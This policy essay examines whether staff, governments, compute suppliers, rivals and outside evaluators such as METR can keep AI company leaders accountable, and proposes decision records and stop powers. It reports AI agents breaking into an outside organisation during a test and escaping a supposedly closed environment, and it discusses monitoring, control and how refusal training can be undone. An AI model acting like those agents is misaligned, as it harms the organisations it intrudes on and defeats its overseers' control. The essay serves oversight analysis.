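The market is already concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarians, such as overreliance on automation and gaps in oversight, don't necessarily require advanced AI.

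By late 2026, the US government's dependence on AI had not protected suppliers from it, as the Defense Department's break with Anthropic showed. When several suppliers offer roughly equal quality, a government can depend heavily on AI without depending on any one company. But if all the suppliers opposed the same law, the government would have nobody to switch to.

### Citizens who matter less to the economy

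Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence the institutions around them. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do it without trying, because economies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. A government that neglected its people's education and health would eventually have less to tax and a weaker army.

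If AI did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of AI, and most tax revenue would come from their profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue and therefore need their citizens less. Elections might continue, but officials would lose less by ignoring the results. Voters would then have less power over the leaders of AI companies, whom they influence mainly through officials. An attorney general, for example, might hesitate to sue a company whose taxes paid for half of the state's schools.

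The government could also stop depending on its citizens. There is little sign of this yet. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes still supply more than 80% of US federal revenue, although part of the income tax falls on investments.

The comparison with oil is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for resource wealth to produce dictatorships. A country with strong institutions may be able to keep them after its government stops needing its people's labour, though no country has had nearly all labour become unnecessary at once.

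Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but he argues that people who expect to lose their jobs and influence will usually organise and fight back. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The industry's money achieved little in the 2026 elections, which favours Jedlička, but voters had not yet lost any of their economic importance.

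### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out the best-known opposing view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and reject treating it as a separate species that might soon outgrow its makers. According to Jotwell, a journal of reviews by legal scholars, they divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation (turning the invention into useful products) and diffusion through society. In their view, most of generative AI's advances so far count as invention, and diffusion is slow. If they are right, institutions will have much longer to adapt than the speed of progress in the laboratory suggests.

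In September 2026 Narayanan applied this view to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads. He argued that people were skipping several steps. Handing a task to AI doesn't automate the whole process it belongs to. Automating the process doesn't necessarily speed up progress, and faster progress is still far from AI that improves itself without people.

His main precedent is software engineering. A year earlier, many people had expected output to explode and programmers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They ship software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that users are much better off, and the companies still need engineers. He also notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives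 at similar ideas.

Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and humans to do the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people enough points in the process to keep control. If he is right, leaders will still need other people, and the cooperation argument fails.

METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, is relevant to one of the steps Narayanan questioned. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up and that AI was probably the main reason. But it measured well-defined tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to help most, so the finding doesn't refute him.

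His argument has a bigger gap as a defence of accountability. A human bottleneck keeps some humans in control, but they could be the wrong ones. In the imaginary company with 50 indispensable researchers, the chief executive may have chosen all 50. Employees can act as a check only if the bottleneck includes people who might say no.

Narayanan also accepts that the balance could break if AI built its successors in a closed loop without people, which researchers call full recursive self-improvement. He thinks regulators should target that process directly. OpenAI has said nobody should attempt it until they can do so safely, and Kaplan wants to avoid doing it without human oversight. So the critics and two leading developers largely agree on what the greatest danger is.

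### Chips, electricity and money

Even a company with no human staff would need chips, buildings and power, and would depend on outsiders for most of them. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and nobody can hide it or quickly move it abroad. To stop a training run, a government could order the local utility to cut the power, and its officials wouldn't need to understand the model.

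Anthropic acknowledges that shortages of chips, energy or grid connections might limit AI progress, but doesn't expect it to stall. Developers also need money, and Anthropic has committed to buying computing power that costs far more than the cash it has.

AI companies would depend less on outside funding if AI became profitable enough to pay for its own expansion. Their physical dependence on others should last longer, since a chip factory takes years to build and thousands of people to run. Robots could eventually reduce that dependence too, though they would first have to become much more capable. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1.

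The state's control over chips and electricity is probably the best reason to doubt that a chief executive could escape accountability on his own. It offers much less protection if the government is also a threat. Forethought lists heads of state, along with the leaders of AI companies, among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president could use his control over data centres to demand exclusive access to AI systems, or he and a chief executive could work together if each found the other more useful than the public.

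### Rivals, better tools and models that refuse

Competition limits what one leader can do. Rivals can hire away unhappy researchers, take over government contracts and expose exaggerated claims. Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher if a single project leads the world. It expects the number of leading projects to shrink because costs are rising, governments may merge projects, and the first company to automate its research may leave the others behind. In 2026 there were still several leading projects.

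But competition also gives every company a reason to replace its staff with AI quickly. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to firms that don't. Competition may therefore weaken employees' influence at every company, even as it stops any one company from dominating the rest.

Overseers can use AI too. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026 and found that an automated monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most serious go to a human. No team of people could have checked a billion decisions, so AI makes a new kind of supervision possible. However, people see only about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and they rely on AI to pick the right ones. The monitors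 also belong to the company, so a regulator would need similar tools and access to the same records to supervise it this way.

Developers can train models to refuse illegitimate orders. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If such training worked perfectly, an AI workforce could be harder to corrupt than a human one, because it would have no shares or career to protect and every copy would refuse.

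Whoever trains a model to refuse illegitimate orders can retrain it to obey them. Forethought reports that employees at AI companies already have access to versions with few safeguards. Illegitimate orders are also hard to define in advance, because leaders have real authority and, in a constitutional crisis, even judges may disagree about who is entitled to give instructions. A model that refused too readily would be less useful and might obstruct lawful decisions.

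### Where the two sides part

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that each of the main claims about approaching superintelligence covers the direction of change as well as its speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will do more and more AI research and still doubt that it will transform the world within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), however, think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. They explain this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

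Much of the dispute over accountability is about whether AI companies can do without people who are free to refuse, and whether governments will use their power over the companies while they still have it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the useful point that concentrated power doesn't by itself prove permanent disempowerment, so pessimists must also explain why the available means of correction would fail. Optimists should explain who would use those means, and when.

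| Question | Evidence that the levers are weakening | Evidence that they are holding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do leaders still need their staff? | Many researchers leave a developer and its progress hardly slows | Departures delay models, and leaders make concessions to prevent them |
| Does automating research speed up progress? | METR finds a growing acceleration at several companies, including on open-ended work | AI leads nearly all research tasks, but models improve no faster |
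| Can outsiders see the best models? | Companies keep stronger models internal for longer and redact more | Independent evaluators test them before wide internal use and publish their evidence |
| Will governments punish their suppliers? | An agency drops a strong case because it can't replace the company's models | An agency penalises its main supplier and switches to another |
| Do rivals keep up? | One developer stays clearly ahead for a year or more | The lead keeps changing hands |
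| Do governments still need their citizens' work? | Labour's share of income falls sharply and AI profits provide much of the tax revenue | Labour's share stays near 60% |

A mass resignation would be the most informative of these tests, but it is also the rarest, and once a leader can safely ignore one, employees will learn this too late to act on it. Until then, the best substitute is the kind of figure Anthropic published in September, though no other leading developer has to publish a comparable one.

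## Can the levers be made to act in time?

A lever can remain strong but act too late to matter. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the company still needed its staff, its customers and the state's permission to operate, but the attack on Hugging Face had happened about four months earlier.

### How long each lever took

The table gives one case for each of the main levers. It shows the delay between the first known sign of trouble and the first response that the company or its leader couldn't simply ignore. The last column shows how much the world's capacity to run AI agents would grow during that delay at 4.6-fold a year, the rate that the research group Epoch AI estimated for the year to mid-2026.

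| Lever | First sign | First response with force | Delay | Agent capacity multiplies by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export control on Anthropic | Not public | Withdrawal of two models, 12 June 2026 | Unknown, but immediate once officials acted | Unknown |
| Dismissal of Sam Altman | Executives' complaints to directors, October 2023 | Dismissal, 17 November 2023 | About 1 month | 1.1 |
| Investigation of OpenAI | Unauthorised traffic, May 2026 | State and federal subpoenas, by mid-October 2026 | 5 months | 1.9 |
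| California's suit against OpenAI | Unauthorised traffic, May 2026 | Complaint, 16 November 2026 | 6 months | 2.1 |
| Midterm elections | Unauthorised traffic, May 2026 | New committee chairs can issue subpoenas, January 2027 | 8 months | 2.8 |
| Injury suit against Character.AI | Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | 23 months | 19 |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction of its vetoed predecessor, February 2024 | Law in force, January 2026 | 23 months | 19 |

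If capacity to run agents grew steadily at 4.6-fold a year, it nearly doubled (4.6^(5/12) ≈ 1.9) between the first signs of trouble in May and the October subpoenas in the OpenAI investigation. Growth may have been uneven, because large data centres open all at once and Epoch expects the pace to slow. The estimate also covers AI chips worldwide, not just OpenAI's, and for the cases that began in 2024 it only illustrates what an equally long delay would mean now. More capacity doesn't make any single agent more dangerous, but it lets companies run more of them, and the number of investigators isn't growing as fast as capacity.

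The quickest levers were quick partly because the people using them skipped steps, so speed doesn't necessarily make a lever better. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond, and had to take him back within days. The Commerce Department acted under a law that largely exempts it from judicial review. (The October date for the executives' complaints about Altman comes from Helen Toner's later account.)

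OpenAI's own engineers did not understand what they had seen until about two months into the six months before California's lawsuit. No subpoena could have shortened that delay, because nobody outside the company knew there was anything to investigate.

Anthropic's slowest discovery took longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems during a January test. Anthropic missed the break-in when it first searched, in July. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the incident on 9 September, about eight months after it happened.

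Faster courts and legislatures would therefore solve only part of the problem. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out that neither the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls nor the government's AI testing centre has a mandate to require reports of AI incidents. The agency that can act fastest therefore depends on companies to volunteer the information it needs to act.

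### How much time is left?

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the goal of building a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is 15 months after December 2026, about as long as Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI took to settle. The date is a goal rather than a forecast, and the head of a company that needs investors has a reason to sound confident.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. By November 2025 he thought events were moving more slowly than the scenario, and he roughly expected AI to be able to match people at nearly all work "around 2030". Most of the acceleration that METR has since measured at Anthropic came after he said this.

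Researchers as a group have expected slower progress. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so the 2023 forecast is probably a poor guide to what the same people think now. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more fundamentally, because they expect slow adoption to spread AI's economic effects over decades.

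These people are forecasting different things, and none of them predicts when a court or a board will no longer be able to constrain a chief executive. With an automated researcher, a company's leaders might still depend on capital and electricity as much as before. Even the abilities of current models are uncertain. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks weren't hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities.

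If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, legislatures have time to pass a weak law, watch it fail and pass a better one, as they have done with banks and medicines. If Altman meets his goal, California could repeat the SB 53 process once and still finish too late. Governments can't wait to learn which forecast is correct, because a law that takes two years to write has to be started two years before it's needed. Even governments that doubt the short forecasts have reason to start now if they aren't willing to rely entirely on the long ones.

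### Records, clocks and a power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to begin by completing a written record of each important decision before it takes effect. It would include the evidence, any objections, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and the name of the one person who made it. If something went badly wrong, a review would judge whether that person had decided reasonably given what was known at the time. They warn against judging only by results, giving the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

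The company would pay for these records and employ everyone named in them, so it could fire an awkward critic. The public version would leave out critics' names to reduce that risk. The records also can't settle a disagreement, but they show who overrode whom. With them, California's lawyers would at least know who decided in June not to stop OpenAI's suspicious evaluation.

The proposal's most original part is two published numbers: how long a company took to build a model, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope it had defined beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the questions about the last one. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building.

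Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and a single outside team needs six months to review each one. The company finishes models in months 4, 8 and 12, and the team finishes reviewing them in months 10, 16 and 22. The wait for a completed review grows from six months to eight and then ten, and when the third model is ready, the team has reviewed only the first. With more teams, no model would wait for its review to start, but each review would still end two months after the next model was finished.

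To prevent this, the company would announce in advance what a review must settle before the next big step. It would have an incentive to start the building clock late or define the review narrowly, so the proposal calls for an outside supervisor to keep both clocks.

That supervisor could also stop a company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so no single company could cut off a critic's funding. The person with the power to stop this work would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. A disagreement would go to a named senior manager, then the company's board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. The supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, but only the independent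 body could extend it, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal.

Companies could create all this by contract before any legislature acts. New York's banks did something similar in the nineteenth century, when their clearing house examined members during panics and suspended or expelled those that failed. But a company facing a costly stop could still withdraw from the contract, and the paper acknowledges that lasting supervision needs a law. It also discloses that three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the idea.

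The list of stoppable actions should also include restarting or continuing a test after an unexplained alarm. When the agents operated outside their test environment in July 2026, nobody at OpenAI had decided to let them. The staff believed the environment was closed, so a supervisor who could act only on a decision to open it would have had nothing to stop.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

The lasting access that Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators in September 2026 falls short of this. Amodei's plan lets evaluators check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at the companies' plans in October and found that no company had said who outside it could stop anything.

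Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company, and Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

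METR's terms with Anthropic have improved quickly. For a September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), METR had ten business days of access, relied heavily on test scores and answers that Anthropic supplied, and let the company review and edit the text. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication under the October terms. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information, but METR is allowed to disclose the removal and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

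Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses the social ties and says it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI companies. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

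He is right about authority and perhaps too harsh about the rest. METR did the September work without payment and relies on donations, so it wouldn't lose a fee by publishing bad news. Accenture's position is more awkward, since it has a business partnership with Anthropic. People who understand frontier models will usually know others who build them, but METR has been willing to criticise the company in print. Still, if METR publishes over Anthropic's objections, Anthropic can end its access, so an evaluator that wants to keep working with the company has some reason to be selective about which disagreements it pursues.

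### What METR could and couldn't establish

The best evidence of what such evaluators can do is METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the second report, published in August, ran to 186 pages and raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed that a gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

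Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Examples omitted from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

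That is more useful than a pass or a fail. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would learn that the risk was low. The review adds that this may stop being true as the models improve. Outsiders couldn't have been as confident of that without someone who had seen the confidential version.

The review was also limited. It was written under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, although Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. They could test its argument, but if the company had overlooked another incident, as it had overlooked the one from January, they had no independent way to find it.

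METR had similarly judged an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, and agreed largely because Claude Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for months without anyone reporting that it could automate research in a key field. Months of public use provide good evidence about a model, but only after the company has decided to release it.

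The review process has a built-in delay. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the date the August report covered, and its review of automated research 113 days after that date. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, that length had almost doubled by the time the second review came out. Anthropic had issued the safety documentation for Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, so the reviewers were describing an earlier state of the company.

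Permanent access should shorten the wait, and it may also have benefits that don't appear in a review's findings. Anthropic found its January break-in because staff were preparing files for METR, before METR had reached any conclusion about them. Outside review can also cover several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from agents that the companies use internally.

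### A limit all the companies would share

A supervisor who can stop one company can't stop its rivals. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

They need a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives the correct words. It is easy to calculate, and it has fallen fairly predictably as models have grown.

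Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later. He offered to work with OpenAI but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. A cap on perplexity would leave that training unlimited and give companies a reason to do more of it. A model could then become much better at hacking without getting any better at predicting text.

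Kaplan's objection seems correct, but it applies more to the proposed measure than to a shared limit. A set of confidential tests for hacking, long projects and AI research would be harder to game, though someone would have to replace the tests as models mastered them. The companies would also have to decide who runs the tests, who pays for them, and what happens when a company reaches a limit and insists that its safeguards are good enough. If the companies fund the testers and can replace them, the limit will hold only as long as the companies tolerate it. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless a government approved it.

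Still, a shared limit would address the strongest excuse for not stopping, which is that a rival would carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest making such commitments binding only after a set number of companies have signed, as is common with treaties.

### The pause that Anthropic promised

Anthropic has already tried binding itself unilaterally. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to drop that commitment and rely more on disclosure, including the Risk Reports. The commitment isn't publicly known to have stopped any training runs in the 29 months it was in force.

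In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among Anthropic's failures to live up to its stated concerns. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that Anthropic could do more for safety from the front of the industry, where others copy it. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse, its support for SB 53 and its fight with the Defense Department. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

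Amodei's argument has some force. If Anthropic paused alone and less careful companies took its customers and researchers, the world might be no safer. A weak promise that the company means to keep is also better than a strong one that everyone expects it to break. But the original promise was valuable because outsiders could use it to predict what Anthropic would do when it had a lot to lose by stopping. Anthropic withdrew the promise as it came to have more to lose, and nobody outside the company had the power to object.

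A leader's promise constrains him most when somebody else must agree before he can take it back. OpenAI can't end its restructuring agreement with California unless the state agrees. METR's access to Anthropic doesn't have that protection yet. SB 53 falls in between, because a company must keep the promises in its published framework but may rewrite them.

### What bank supervisors did and didn't do

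Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators. The comparison flatters the evaluators, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who can dismiss the overseer | What happens on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named decision owner (proposed) | The company | The company | The record shows who overrode the objection |
| Supervisor with a stop (proposed) | A fund that all companies pay into | Not the company | Escalation with deadlines, then a stop and an appeal |
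| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors, on the terms of its September work | Anthropic can end the access | METR can publish, subject to redactions |
| Shared capability limits (proposed) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Bank supervision | The state or a levy on banks | The state | Warnings, orders, restrictions, loss of the licence |

Yet Credit Suisse had a supervisor with nearly everything in the last row, and the bank still failed. According to its own account, published in December 2023, the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 problems that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. It also opened enforcement proceedings, reprimanded the bank and required more capital. Customers withdrew about 110 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022. On 15 March 2023, FINMA and the Swiss central bank confirmed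 that Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, the government announced the bank's emergency sale to UBS.

So a lack of information wasn't the main problem. FINMA blamed gaps in its powers and asked for the ability to fine banks and a regime for holding individual senior managers responsible, neither of which it had. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's management but also criticised FINMA for granting relief that made the bank's capital look stronger. Another, simpler explanation is that using FINMA's strongest power, taking away the licence, would have caused much of the damage that supervision exists to prevent, so a supervisor can always find a reason to wait before doing that to a bank with customers all over the world.

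A supervisor of AI companies would face the same temptation to hold back if its only serious power were to withdraw a model that hospitals and ministries use every day. It would need smaller powers that it could use often without much harm, such as halting one test for three days. Even these smaller powers can go unused. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's Risk Reports but hasn't done so.

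American banking law tries to make reluctant regulators act by limiting their discretion. In the 1980s regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open for years, which made the eventual losses larger. Since 1991 the law has required them to impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls. If its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, they must generally close it or take control within 90 days.

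Automatic rules work only if somebody measures the right thing. Silicon Valley Bank officially had plenty of capital shortly before it collapsed in March 2023, because its accounts didn't include most of the losses on its bonds. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the time, about three times as many as similar banks, but none forced anyone to act.

Mehta proposes automatic safeguards of this kind for models that companies use internally. One of his measures multiplies a model's effective training compute by two scores from 0 to 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many systems and people it could affect. If a company raised a model's reach from 0.1 to 0.5, the total would grow fivefold and the company would have to tighten network isolation, do more testing or get an independent audit. Another measure counts the hours that experts spend trying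 to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers with deeper access. With his illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as much as five hours with an ordinary user's access.

The numbers are placeholders, and AI has no measure as well established as a bank's capital ratio. Multiplying capability by reach also understates the risk of a very capable model in a supposedly sealed environment, because its reach, and therefore its score, is close to zero. OpenAI's agents would have looked safe on that measure until they got out. Mehta anticipates this by giving powerful models a minimum reach score and having a dangerous test result trigger tighter controls immediately.

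A cruder rule would be enough for the kind of failure that happened in July. If an agent's activity suggests that it has reached a network it shouldn't, the test stops until someone outside the team explains why it is safe to continue. The developer could write that rule today, and a supervisor could check the logs to see whether staff followed it. False alarms would waste some computing time. The rule would have applied at OpenAI by 27 June, when responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation, a week before the agents crashed an internal server.
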